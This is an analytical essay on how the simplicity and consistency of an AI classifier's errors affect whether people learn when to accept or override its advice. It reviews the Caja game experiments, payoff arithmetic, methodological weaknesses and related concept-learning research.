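# How simple and how consistent an AI's errors are, and what that does to human-AI teams

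## Accepting or overriding an AI's advice, and the game used to study it

In AI-advised decision making, an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether to place a heart failure patient in a special outpatient programme to prevent readmission within 30 days of discharge. The programme is costly and not every patient needs it. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, uses the patient's record to predict whether the patient will be readmitted, and the doctor accepts or overrides that prediction. In *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure*, Bayati, Braverman and colleagues (2014) built such a model and studied how its predictions could guide which patients receive an intervention. They wrote that predictions about individual patients had been little used until then, partly because their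 accuracy was limited.

A classifier with limited accuracy can still be useful to a doctor. Suppose its predictions are right for four patients in five. A doctor who accepts every prediction is also right for four in five and makes no use of her own knowledge, while one who ignores every prediction gets no benefit from the classifier. To do better than either she or the classifier would alone, she has to accept the predictions mostly where they are right and override them mostly where they are wrong, which requires knowing something about where the errors fall. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied in the laboratory how much she has to know and what kinds of error a person can learn to foresee.

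On average, people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found g = 0.64 against the person alone and g = −0.23 against the better of the two. Hedges' g is the gap between two average performances, measured in standard deviations; by the usual conventions, the gain is medium to large and the loss is small. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern for generative AI, with g = 0.53 against people alone, over 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and g = −0.35 against the better of the two, over the 171 effect sizes that allowed the comparison. AI agents did the searching, reading and extracting for the newer analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage,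 so its exact figures deserve some caution.

The 2024 averages combine two opposite results. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in those data used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the AI's 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it. Their hypothesis doesn't explain how someone with no special skill at the task could learn to tell.

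Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study ran a single session with a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer had been right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback. The pooled effect of working as a team, compared with the better partner alone, was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is credibly different from zero, and the interval for the difference between them extends just below zero. No study varied the feedback, so the studies that gave it may differ from the rest in some other way. The finding is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that people need to see an AI fail before they can predict its failures.

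*Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) reports experiments with more than 1,500 participants in which the AI's explanations raised the team's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Overall, explanations gave almost no gain over displaying the AI's confidence. Bansal takes this as a sign that users' beliefs about the AI's errors did not match its actual errors.

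### Error boundaries and mental models

To define such a mismatch, Bansal and colleagues describe the team's work as a cycle. At time t, the environment supplies an input xₜ, such as a patient. The AI, h, recommends an action h(xₜ), and the person makes a decision uₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ, which depends on the decision, the best possible action, and the resources used, such as the person's time. The team's performance is the sum of the rewards over all rounds.

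The AI's error boundary is a function f that assigns true or false to each input together with the AI's answer to it:

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

The error boundary has the value T where the classifier's answer is correct and F where it is wrong. It is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which separates the patients the classifier expects to return from those it expects to stay at home. Either prediction can be right or wrong, so both can appear on each side of the error boundary.

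The person's mental model, in the narrow sense needed here, is a belief about the same division:

m : x′ → {T, F}

The prime in x′ shows that these are the features of the case the person can see, which may differ from the features the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient does not take her medicines, something the record omits, while the classifier may use recent trends in test results that the doctor has not looked at. A fuller mental model would give a probability instead of a yes or no, and could also take account of the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

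A person who acts on m makes a mistake whenever m differs from f. If m is T and f is F, they accept a wrong answer (a false accept), and if m is F and f is T, they override a right one (a false override). The set-up doesn't allow partial responses, such as shifting one's own estimate a little towards the AI's. People do that in practice, but limiting them to accepting or overriding makes it much easier to see what they believe about the AI.

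### What makes errors easy or hard to learn

*Parsimony* concerns the length of the rule that describes the error region, the set of inputs on which the AI errs. Bansal and colleagues write such rules in a standard logical form. A literal is one condition, such as "the patient is old". A conjunction joins literals with "and", and a rule is one conjunction or several joined with "or". "Young and low blood pressure" is one conjunction of two literals. "Old and high blood pressure, or young and low blood pressure" is two such conjunctions, so it is less parsimonious. A real classifier's errors may not fit a short rule of this form. The researchers chose the form because it let them vary complexity in an experiment without further assumptions about how people mentally represent errors.

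*Stochasticity* is how much the errors depart from the rule. If a classifier is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and no one else, its error boundary is non-stochastic. If it gets 10% of those patients right, the boundary is somewhat stochastic, but the errors are one-sided because they all fall within that group. If it is also sometimes wrong about other patients, the errors are two-sided.

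Bansal and colleagues name three sources of stochasticity, one of which is generalisation. A model that fits every training case tends to do badly on new cases, so developers often settle for a simpler model that gets some cases near its decision boundary wrong. These cases may follow no rule that a user could state.

Another source of stochasticity is a difference between the information the AI uses and the information the person sees. Suppose a classifier errs for young patients with low blood pressure only when a certain blood test is also out of range. A doctor who sees the test result can learn exactly when the classifier errs, but a doctor who doesn't see it can't tell which of these patients the classifier will get wrong. This kind of stochasticity therefore depends on both the AI and the user.

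The last source is chance in the outcome. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and a model that uses only those records can't predict both correctly.

Bansal and colleagues point out that there can also be a trade-off between parsimony and stochasticity. In the blood-test example, the rule "young and low blood pressure" is short but has exceptions, which can be removed by lengthening the rule to include "and test out of range".

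*Task dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each case. It is a property of the task, not of the AI's errors, but it affects how hard the errors are to find. If each feature has two values, such as red or blue, and a rule is one conjunction of two literals, three features allow 12 rules and seven allow 84. If a rule may join two of these conjunctions with "or", the number of pairs to consider rises from 66 with three features to 3,486 with seven, though some pairs reduce to simpler rules. Each further feature adds candidates that a handful of observed errors cannot rule out, even though nobody checks the candidates one at a time. Showing the doctor the blood test would therefore remove the exceptions but give her one more feature to think about.

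### The Caja game

Bansal and colleagues studied these properties with Caja, an open-source game. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game to study what happens when a developer replaces an AI with a newer version. In the game, 100 objects pass along an assembly line, one per round, and the player decides whether each is defective. Each object has a few visible features, such as colour, size and shape. An AI named Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept the recommendation or click a button marked "compute", which does the task without Marvin and always gives the right answer. The game then shows the result and adds or subtracts money.

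The game labels objects "defective" or "not defective" by a randomly generated rule, so players can't bring or acquire any skill at spotting defective objects. The only useful thing to learn is which objects Marvin gets wrong. If Marvin errs on small circles, a player who works this out will choose "compute" for small circles and "accept" for everything else.

This design isolates the mental model very cleanly by removing things that matter elsewhere. A doctor who knows nothing about the classifier can sometimes catch a wrong prediction because she knows medicine, but Caja players have no subject knowledge to help them. They also get immediate and complete feedback. A doctor waits up to 30 days to find out whether a patient returns, and if she has placed the patient in the outpatient programme, the programme may be why the patient stays at home, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether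 the prediction was right. Caja therefore gives people close to ideal conditions for learning an error boundary. If players cannot learn a kind of error there, it will probably be hard to learn in a clinic too, at least from experience alone. Success in the game is weaker evidence about the clinic.

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 for each condition, paid them 20 dollars an hour on average, and excluded the bottom quarter by performance to remove people who clicked without trying. This must also have removed some players who tried but never found the rule, so the scores probably overstate how well the average person would do, though comparisons between conditions are less affected.

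### Payoffs and the break-even error rate

The player earns 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Computing the answer instead earns and loses nothing, which can be read as getting the right answer but spending effort that cancels out its value. The unequal payoffs imitate high-stakes decisions, where the harm from a mistake far outweighs the benefit of a correct answer.

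Let p be the chance that Marvin is wrong about the object at hand. Accepting then earns, on average,

4(1 − p) − 16p = 4 − 20p cents.

Computing earns 0, so accepting pays only when 4 − 20p is above zero, which means p must be below the break-even error rate of 0.2. If Marvin errs on more than 20% of the objects of some kind, the player should override him on all objects of that kind, including the ones he would have got right. In a region where he errs 90% of the time, accepting loses 14 cents per object on average.

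If accepting correct advice earns a, accepting wrong advice loses b and overriding earns c, the break-even error rate is (a − c)/(a + b). A larger loss from mistakes or a larger gain from overriding lowers this rate. In Caja, it would drop from 20% to 10% if computing earned 2 cents.

If Marvin is right about 80 of the 100 objects, a player who accepts everything earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents and loses 20 × 16 = 320 cents, ending with zero. A player who computes everything also ends with zero. Any score above zero therefore means that the team has done better than either Marvin or the person alone, and the player can reliably achieve this only by learning where Marvin errs. Some ways of playing the 100 rounds compare as follows.

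| What the player does | Objects accepted | Objects computed | Team accuracy | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 80% | 0 cents |
| Computes everything | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0 cents |
| Overrides 10 of the 20 errors and no right answers | 90 | 10 | 90% | 160 cents |
| Overrides all 20 errors and 40 right answers | 40 | 60 | 100% | 160 cents |
| Overrides exactly the 20 errors | 80 | 20 | 100% | 320 cents |

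The game measures team score because team accuracy would not separate good players from bad ones. In the table, a player who never trusts Marvin and a player who knows Marvin's error boundary exactly both have perfect accuracy, but the first earns nothing and the second earns the maximum. The score also weights the two kinds of mistake differently. A false accept costs 16 cents compared with computing, while a false override forgoes 4 cents compared with accepting.

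By the same arithmetic, a more accurate AI can be less valuable to a team. Suppose a second Marvin is right about 90 objects in 100, but his 10 errors follow no pattern that the player can see. His error rate is 10% for every kind of object, which is below break-even, so the best policy is to accept everything, which earns 360 − 160 = 200 cents. The first Marvin makes twice as many errors but is worth 320 cents to a player who knows his rule from the start. A player who has to discover the rule loses 16 cents for each false accept. If she makes no other mistakes, she finishes with 208 cents after seven false accepts, still ahead of the 200 she would earn with the second Marvin, but with 192 after eight. Which Marvin is the better partner therefore depends on how quickly people find the rule.

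## The first experiment: simple and complex error rules

Bansal and colleagues first gave Marvin errors that followed a rule with no exceptions, to see how easily people find such a rule. For some players, the rule was a pair of conditions, such as "red and square". For others, it was either of two pairs, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Teams with the single-pair rule scored higher.

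Some features are easier to notice than others, which could have distorted this comparison. If colour is easier to notice than size, people will find a rule about colour sooner, whatever its form. The researchers varied the features among players whose rules had the same form. For example, one player's Marvin failed on red squares and another's failed on blue circles. With 25 players in each condition, random assignment balances the features only roughly.

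The paper describes the outcome as the cumulative score, but Bansal's thesis, which reports the same experiments, labels it the score over the last 50 rounds. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, the most a player can earn in 50 rounds is 1.60 dollars. Counting only these rounds leaves out most of the money players lose while learning. A player who works out a complicated rule in round 49 gets the same score as one who works out a simple rule in round 10. The gap between the two conditions therefore reflects what players still had not learned halfway through the game, and probably understates how much money the more complicated rule cost them overall.

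### How players came to know the rule

On average, players learned. Bansal and colleagues compared what each player earned in a round with what someone who knew Marvin's error boundary would have earned. The difference was large at first, mainly on objects that Marvin got wrong, and for most players it shrank to zero as the game went on.

One worker's game illustrates how this happens. Her objects had three visible features, and Marvin failed on small circles. Early on she accepted a wrong answer about a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and began to override Marvin on small red circles, then on red circles in general. Meanwhile she kept accepting Marvin's answers about small blue circles and losing money, until she learned to override those as well. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she began to treat all small circles the same way and played perfectly from then on. Most of her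 mistakes came before round 45.

Bansal and colleagues distinguish two ways a belief like hers can be partly right. An over-fitted belief leaves out some of the objects that Marvin gets wrong, as "small red circles" does. An over-generalised belief includes objects that he gets right, as "all small objects" would. The belief "red circles" does both, because it leaves out the small blue circles and includes the large red ones.

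Under these payoffs, some of these beliefs cost the player more than others. Suppose Marvin makes 20 errors in 100 rounds, 10 on small red circles and 10 on small blue circles, and the 80 right answers are spread evenly over the other six kinds of object. A player who held one belief for the whole game would earn roughly the following.

| Objects the player overrides | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers overridden | Team score |
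|---|---|---|---|
| Small circles (the true rule) | 0 | 0 | 320 cents |
| All small objects | 0 | 27 | 213 cents |
| Small red circles | 10 | 0 | 160 cents |
| Red circles | 10 | 13 | 107 cents |

A player with the over-generalised belief makes nearly three times as many mistakes as one with the over-fitted belief but still earns more, because each mistake costs 4 cents instead of 16. A player who isn't sure how far Marvin's errors extend should therefore start by overriding too often.

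Choices alone don't prove that a player has a rule in mind, so the researchers also asked players to describe when they thought Marvin was wrong. Without looking at the players' scores, the researchers sorted the descriptions from 150-round games into correct, partial, unsure and wrong. According to Bansal, players with correct descriptions scored highest, followed by those with partial ones, and players whose descriptions were unsure or wrong scored lowest. This is good evidence that high scores came with knowledge that people could put into words, but weaker evidence that the knowledge caused the scores, because an attentive player is likely both to play well and to write a good description.

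### More features and more conditions

Bansal and colleagues also varied how many features the player could see. When they kept the rule to one conjunction of two literals, scores fell as the number of visible features rose from three to six. Bansal reports a similar result for other forms of rule.

With more features, the player has more candidate rules to discard. A feature that differs between two errors can't be part of the rule, so she can eliminate it. But each irrelevant feature has an even chance of matching by accident, so she usually needs to see several errors to eliminate four of them, and she loses 16 cents for each error she accepts.

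Bansal and colleagues recommend reducing the number of features where possible, and weighing how much each feature improves the AI's accuracy against how much it reduces the user's understanding. In this experiment the extra features had nothing to do with the errors, so hiding them would not have hurt the player. A developer in a hospital, however, doesn't know in advance which features are safe to hide.

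In the last comparison, the researchers used a single conjunction and varied its length from two literals to as many as six. For a given number of visible features, scores rose with the number of literals. This is awkward for the theory, because by the researchers' definition a rule with more literals is more complex and less parsimonious, so it should have been harder to learn. They suggest that scores rose because the errors become more specific.

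### Rule length or the number of objects to learn

"More specific" could mean that the error region shrinks. If every feature has two equally common values, a quarter of all objects are red squares, an eighth are small red squares, and only one in 64 satisfies a conjunction of six literals. Adding another conjunction with "or" enlarges the region. "Red and square, or small and circle" covers half of all objects.

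If the game had shown objects in these natural proportions, the comparisons would have been a poor measure of learning. Marvin would have been right 75% of the time with the single conjunction and 50% of the time with two. Over 50 rounds, a player who knew the rule perfectly would have earned $1.50 with one conjunction and $1.00 with two, so earnings would have been higher under the simpler rule even for players with nothing left to learn.

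Bansal and colleagues evidently meant to rule this out, since they conclude that systems with "exactly the same accuracy" can produce different team performance. Their paper doesn't explain how they kept the accuracy the same while changing the rule. The thesis gives 80% as Marvin's starting accuracy in the closely related experiments on updates, and the scores suggest a similar figure here. If objects appeared in their natural proportions, a player who accepted everything would earn about $1.69 in 50 rounds with a rule of five literals, and about $1.84 with six. But Bansal plots the scores for two to six literals on a scale that stops at $1.50, just below the $1.60 that a perfect player earns when Marvin is right 80% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the game showed objects from small error regions more often than they would appear by chance, to keep the error rate near 20%.

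This would remove the difference in accuracy, but not the difference in how often players see each kind of object in the error region. Let n be the number of visible features and k the number of literals in a single conjunction. The other n − k features can take any value, so the error region contains 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ kinds of object. If Marvin always makes 20 errors in 100 rounds, the player sees each kind more often when the region contains fewer kinds.

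| Error rule | Visible features | Literals | Kinds of object Marvin gets wrong | Average appearances of each in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conjunction | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| One conjunction | 3 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| One conjunction | 6 | 2 | 16 | 1.25 |
| One conjunction | 6 | 6 | 1 | 20 |
| "Red and square, or small and circle" | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A player facing the six-literal rule can simply remember what one object looks like instead of working out a rule, because that object turns up about every fifth round and Marvin is always wrong about it. Memorizing objects doesn't work for a two-literal rule with six visible features, because most of the 16 kinds of object that fit the rule appear only once or twice in the whole game.

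Rule length accounts for only one of the three results, the lower scores with two conjunctions. It makes no prediction about extra features, and it predicts the opposite of the observed effect of extra literals. The number of kinds of object accounts for all three results because it rises with a second conjunction and with each visible feature, and falls with each added literal. Adding one feature and one literal together leaves the number of kinds unchanged, so players with three features and a two-literal rule should do about as well as players with four features and a three-literal rule. The existing data could test this prediction.

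These results don't prove that players memorised objects. A player who looks for a rule by keeping only the features that all the errors share would also benefit from a longer conjunction, because it leaves fewer irrelevant features to discard. But the literal-count result does rule out the simple reading of parsimony, in which a shorter rule is always easier for the user. If these results are right, a developer who took the definition literally and shortened Marvin's rule from "small red circles" to "small circles" would make Marvin harder to work with.

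### How much weight the comparisons can bear

The text of the paper reports no significance tests for these results. If the researchers removed the lowest quarter of players within each condition, about 19 remained in each. With groups of that size, two averages must differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation to be significant at the usual 5% level. A smaller true effect could easily go undetected, or show up in one pair of conditions and not in another. The trends are more convincing than any single comparison because they span several conditions, though the paper says only that performance "generally" decreases with the number of features.

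Removing the lowest scorers is a bigger worry, because the score is also the outcome being compared. Suppose each group has 25 players, and one never finds the simple rule while six never find the complicated one. Dropping the six lowest scorers from each group would remove every player who failed, and the two rules would look equally easy. If six and 12 players failed instead, the same cut would widen the gap in success rates from 24 percentage points to 32. So the exclusion can hide a difference or exaggerate it, although it won't reverse the order of two conditions if players do better in one of them at every level of ability. It also reduces the spread of scores, so error bars calculated from the remaining scores would be too narrow.

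It is also unclear whether the exclusion removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers in each condition or the lowest-scoring quarter overall. An overall cut would remove more people from the hard conditions than from the easy ones and make the hard rules look easier than they were. An attention check that didn't depend on the score, such as a few questions about the instructions, would have avoided both problems.

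Other researchers have been slow to follow this up. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, still says in its abstract that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors. There is much older evidence, though, on whether simple rules are easier to learn.

### What the psychology of concept learning adds

"The objects that Marvin gets wrong" is what psychologists call a concept, a category whose members people can learn to tell from non-members. In a typical experiment, a person sees one object at a time, guesses whether it belongs, and finds out whether the guess was right. Caja adds money and makes one kind of mistake cost four times as much as the other, but the person still has to learn a concept. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe a research programme on which rules of this type, such as "large and red and round", people find easy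 or hard. They consider the work of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins in 1961 and of the psychologist Jacob Feldman in 2000 to be its high point.

Shepard and his colleagues used objects with three features of two values each, which gives eight kinds of object. Each concept they studied included four of the eight. Such concepts come in six types that differ in logical structure. In Type I, one feature determines membership, for example when all the red objects are members. In Type II, membership depends on two features together, as when the members are the red squares and the blue circles. Type VI is the most complex, since changing any one feature of any object changes whether it belongs. People learned Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III to V at about the same rate, and Type VI slowest.

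In this design, each of the six types has four kinds of object to remember and puts half of the objects inside the concept, whereas Caja let both numbers vary. If people only memorised members one by one, all six types would be equally hard. They aren't, so structure itself affects difficulty. This supports the central claim of Bansal and colleagues without relying on their own small groups.

Feldman measured the structure of a concept by its Boolean complexity, which is the number of literals in the shortest formula that picks out exactly its members. *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000) describes his experiments, in which people looked at drawings of amoebas that differed in features such as the shape and size of the nucleus, and learned to tell one species from the rest. Feldman tested 41 types of concept, with three or four features and two, three or four members, and compared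 types that had the same number of features and members. Concepts with longer formulas were generally harder to learn. Feldman's later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, presents this as the main finding.

His comparisons suggest how to repeat the Caja experiment without the confusion over region size. One Marvin could fail on small red circles and small blue circles, and another on small red circles and large blue squares. The game can show these kinds of object equally often, so that both Marvins are equally accurate. The first Marvin's errors fit a formula of two literals, "small and circle". The second Marvin's errors share no feature, and their shortest formula needs six literals. If players did worse with the second Marvin, the complexity of the rule would have to be the reason.

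Feldman's measure has its own problems, and one appears in the examples that Bansal and colleagues chose. With three visible features, "red and square, or small and circle" is a Type III concept. Their medical example, in which a classifier fails on old patients with high blood pressure and young patients with low blood pressure, has the structure of Type II. Both rules have two conjunctions of two literals, so they are equally complex under the Caja paper's definition of parsimony, yet Shepard and his colleagues found Type II easier to learn.

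Feldman's figures appeared to explain the difference because they gave Type III a longer formula. But finding the shortest formula is computationally very hard in general, so he relied on approximate methods, which missed a four-literal formula for Type III: "red and square, or small and circle." Both types can be written with four literals, so length doesn't explain why one is easier.

Symmetry may better explain how hard a rule is to learn. In the Type II example with red squares and blue circles, size never matters, so a learner who notices this can ignore size. In Type III, every feature matters for some objects, so the learner can't ignore any of them. Measuring how often an object keeps its membership when one feature changes puts Shepard's types in the right order and predicts much of the difficulty of Feldman's 41. This implies that an AI's users should find errors that depend on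 few features easier to foresee than errors that depend on many, even when the rules are equally long.

Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether people learn rules at all. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* acknowledges that most theories of concept learning at the time held that people store examples and judge new objects by their resemblance to them. The worker who learned about small circles behaved for much of the game like someone collecting examples, first the small red circles and then the small blue ones. She seems to have switched to a rule only after her last mistake. She is one player, chosen to illustrate the process, so her case can't show which view is right.

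The answer affects what would help a user. If people mainly store examples, showing them the same failures repeatedly should help, as should giving them a record to look at. Bansal and colleagues propose something similar, a scratchpad that summarises the errors seen so far, which they think might let users cope with a somewhat more complex error boundary. If people look for rules, telling them which features matter would be more useful.

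Chater considered Feldman's result important within a restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concept. The same question applies to Marvin, whose errors follow rules built from a few features that the screen displays separately, each with a fixed set of values. A radiologist whose software misses faint tumours near the edge of the lung has to work out for herself that faintness and position matter, and counting the literals in a rule doesn't measure how hard that is.

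## The second experiment: errors that always or only sometimes follow the rule

A real classifier rarely gets every case of one kind wrong and all other cases right. In their second experiment, Bansal and colleagues therefore kept the rule simple and varied how reliably Marvin's errors followed it. The objects had three visible features, and the rule was one conjunction of two literals, such as "small and circle". Two probabilities describe each condition, first the chance that Marvin errs on an object outside the error region and then the chance that he errs on one inside it. In the condition (0, 1), he errs on everything inside the region and nothing outside, as in the first experiment. In (0, 0.85) and (0, 0.7), he is still never wrong outside the region but is sometimes right inside it. In (0.15, 0.85), he also errs on about 15% of the objects outside, so his errors are two-sided.

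In the three one-sided conditions, the share of workers who chose the right action rose over the 100 rounds and, according to the researchers, reached 100%. In the two-sided condition it stayed close to 50%, and a straight line fitted through the rounds was almost flat. The researchers had already dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. Team scores fell as the errors departed further from the rule, and fell much more when the errors were two-sided.

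These results appear in two papers. *Beyond Accuracy* plots the share of right choices in each round, while *Updates in Human-AI Teams* plots total scores. Both use the same four pairs of probabilities, the same payoffs, 25 workers per condition and the same exclusion rule, and neither describes its experiment as a repeat of the other's. Bansal reprints them as consecutive chapters of a thesis without stating whether they share data. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a workshop paper from the same year, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) credit the finding about stochasticity to *Updates in Human-AI Teams* alone. The researchers most likely ran the four conditions once and plotted the same games in two ways, so the result should count as one finding.

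### How exceptions change the payoffs

Accepting earns 4 − 20p cents on average when Marvin's chance of error is p. The following figures are calculated from the published payoffs, not reported by the researchers.

| Condition (outside, inside) | Accepting an object inside the region | Accepting an object outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| (0, 0.85) | −13 cents | +4 cents |
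| (0, 0.7) | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| (0.15, 0.85) | −13 cents | +1 cent |

The best policy in every condition is to override inside the region and accept outside it. But the reward for following it is much smaller in the two-sided condition, because Marvin's 15% error rate outside the region is only just below the break-even rate of 20%. Suppose the region holds 20 of the 100 objects. A player can override everything without knowing anything about Marvin. Compared with the best policy, she gives up 320 cents in any of the one-sided conditions, but only 80 cents in the two-sided one.

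This matters for the experiment's most informative comparison, between (0, 0.85) and (0.15, 0.85). Marvin is equally unreliable inside the region in both conditions, so only the errors outside it differ. Adding those errors made the pattern harder to see and also cut the average reward for trusting Marvin by three quarters. Workers may have failed to find the rule, or they may have seen little point in using it.

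Players' dislike of losses makes the problem worse. In the two-sided condition, accepting an object outside the region gives an 85% chance of winning 4 cents and a 15% chance of losing 16. A player who minds losing a cent one and a half times as much as she enjoys winning one would value this gamble at 3.4 − 3.6 = −0.2 cents, so she would rather compute, even if she knew the rule perfectly. Many laboratory studies of risky choice have found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, although it is less clear that they do so when the stakes are a few cents. In the one-sided conditions, dislike of losses can't discourage a player who knows the rule from accepting outside the region, because Marvin is never wrong there.

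### Accuracy or region size

Adding exceptions to the rule also changes Marvin's accuracy, unless the experimenter resizes the region to compensate. Both options are shown below, again by arithmetic.

| Condition | Marvin's accuracy if the region always holds 20% of objects | Region's share of objects if accuracy is always 80% |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 80% | 20% |
| (0, 0.85) | 83% | 23.5% |
| (0, 0.7) | 86% | 28.6% |
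| (0.15, 0.85) | 71% | 7.1% |

Bansal and colleagues don't report which they did, and their remarks support different answers. Their claim to have compared equally accurate systems covers stochasticity too, which implies that they held accuracy constant, presumably at the 80% that Bansal gives as Marvin's starting accuracy. But they also remark that the (0, 0.7) condition "has clearly more rounds where Marvin was correct". If they are comparing it with the other conditions, Marvin was more accurate there, as he would be with a region of fixed size. However, the same sentence also says that less than half of the workers trusted him, so they may only mean that there were more rounds in which Marvin was right and most workers overrode him. The researchers published the game's code, but settling the question would require the settings or logs of these particular games.

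If the region always held 20% of the objects, the two-sided Marvin was the worst AI of the four. A player who accepted all its answers would lose 180 cents on average, while one who did the same in the (0, 0.7) condition would gain 120. Players would also have had a reason to distrust the two-sided Marvin from the start, because the researchers told them its accuracy. Its error rate of 29% would be above the break-even rate, so a player's best choice would be to override every answer until she knew more.

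If accuracy was always 80%, the two-sided condition has a different problem because its region holds only about seven objects in 100. These are divided between two kinds, so each kind appears three or four times in the whole game. About 14 of Marvin's 20 errors fall outside the region that is supposed to describe them. A player who counted only errors would see about three for each kind of object inside the region and just over two for each kind outside. To find the rule, she would also have to notice how often each kind appeared.

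So under one reading the two-sided Marvin is less accurate, and under the other his error region is much smaller and harder to find. Under either reading, the experiment changes more than the consistency of his errors.

### What counts as a right choice

The 50% figure also depends on how the researchers judged a choice. Suppose Marvin errs on 70% of small circles and a player overrides him on one he got right. She chose well according to the rule, because accepting his answers on small circles loses 10 cents on average, but in hindsight she made a false override and missed out on 4 cents.

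The researchers' descriptions support both readings. The caption to their round-by-round plot refers to workers who choose "the optimal action", which sounds like the rule. But their discussion of the (0, 0.7) condition treats the share of right choices in rounds where Marvin was correct as the share of workers who trusted him. That only makes sense if accepting a correct answer always counted as right, as it would in hindsight. The ambiguity comes from their notation, which uses f for both the error boundary and the rule that describes the region. The two are equivalent only when errors follow the rule without exception.

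If the researchers judged choices in hindsight, even a player who knew the rule perfectly could not reach 100% when there are exceptions. With a region of 20%, she would choose correctly in 97% of rounds in the (0, 0.85) condition, 94% in (0, 0.7) and 85% in the two-sided condition. Under either way of judging, workers who stayed near 50% in the two-sided condition were far below what they could have scored by knowing the rule. They also did worse than someone who accepted everything, who would be right in 71% to 93% of rounds, depending on how the researchers set the region and judged the choices. The workers evidently were not following Marvin blindly, since to average 50% they must have overridden him on at least about three in ten of the objects they should have accepted.

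The average could be 50% even if no worker was guessing. If half of them accepted everything and the other half computed everything, the average would stay at exactly 50% for the whole game. A worker who computed everything might have given up on finding the rule, or found it and decided that an average gain of one cent wasn't worth the risk. Plots of individual workers, like the one the researchers published for the woman who learned about small circles, would show which of these happened.

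The evidence that one-sided exceptions make learning harder is less convincing. Bansal and colleagues point to the rounds in the (0, 0.7) condition where Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted him. Some of these rounds would occur even if every worker played perfectly. With a region of 20%, Marvin happens to be right inside it about six times during the game, and a player who knows the rule overrides him each time. The plot shows whether Marvin was right in each round, but not whether the object was inside the region. Low trust in those rounds could therefore mean that workers had learned the rule.

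Team scores don't resolve this, because the researchers divided each score by what an optimal policy would have earned. They did so because the optimal score changes with stochasticity, and which optimum they used matters a great deal.

| Condition | Knows the rule, region always 20% | Knows each answer in hindsight, region always 20% | Knows the rule, accuracy always 80% | Knows each answer in hindsight, accuracy always 80% |
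|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 320 cents | 320 cents | 320 cents | 320 cents |
| (0, 0.85) | 320 cents | 332 cents | 306 cents | 320 cents |
| (0, 0.7) | 320 cents | 344 cents | 286 cents | 320 cents |
| (0.15, 0.85) | 80 cents | 284 cents | 93 cents | 320 cents |

The last column is probably wrong, because it gives the same optimal score for every condition, and the optimal score changed between conditions. The other three remain possible. If the optimal score was calculated with hindsight and the region was always 20%, a player who knew the rule perfectly in the two-sided condition would earn 80 of a possible 284 cents. Her relative score would be 0.28, which would look like a collapse in learning even though she knew the rule. If the optimal score was calculated from the rule, her relative score would be 1, and a low score would reflect what workers actually did.

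The flat line in the round-by-round plot is better evidence. Workers who were learning to use the rule should have moved closer to the ceiling, whether it was 85% or 100%, and on average they hardly did. Workers in the one-sided conditions did improve, which shows that people can cope with a rule that has exceptions, at least when all the exceptions are right answers inside the region.

### Why exceptions make a rule hard to learn

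Psychologists call a category probabilistic when an object's visible features make its membership likely but not certain. To a Caja player, the objects that Marvin gets wrong form such a category whenever the rule for his errors has exceptions. The exceptions need not be random. They may depend on something hidden from the player, such as what is inside the object, just as the blood test is hidden from the doctor.

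One well-known difficulty with such categories is probability matching. In a standard experiment, a person repeatedly predicts which of two lights will come on. Suppose one comes on 70% of the time, in random order. Always predicting that light would be right 70% of the time, but many people predict it on only about 70% of trials, which makes them right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A common explanation is that they keep looking for a pattern. Practice, clear feedback and larger rewards tend to bring people closer to always predicting the more frequent light.

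A Caja player could make the same mistake inside the error region by matching probabilities. In the (0, 0.85) condition, she would accept 15% of the objects there, hoping to catch the ones Marvin gets right. With 20 such objects, she would lose 39 cents over the game. In the (0, 0.7) condition, she would accept 30% and lose 60 cents. Matching could therefore explain a modest drop in scores among players who know exactly where the region is.

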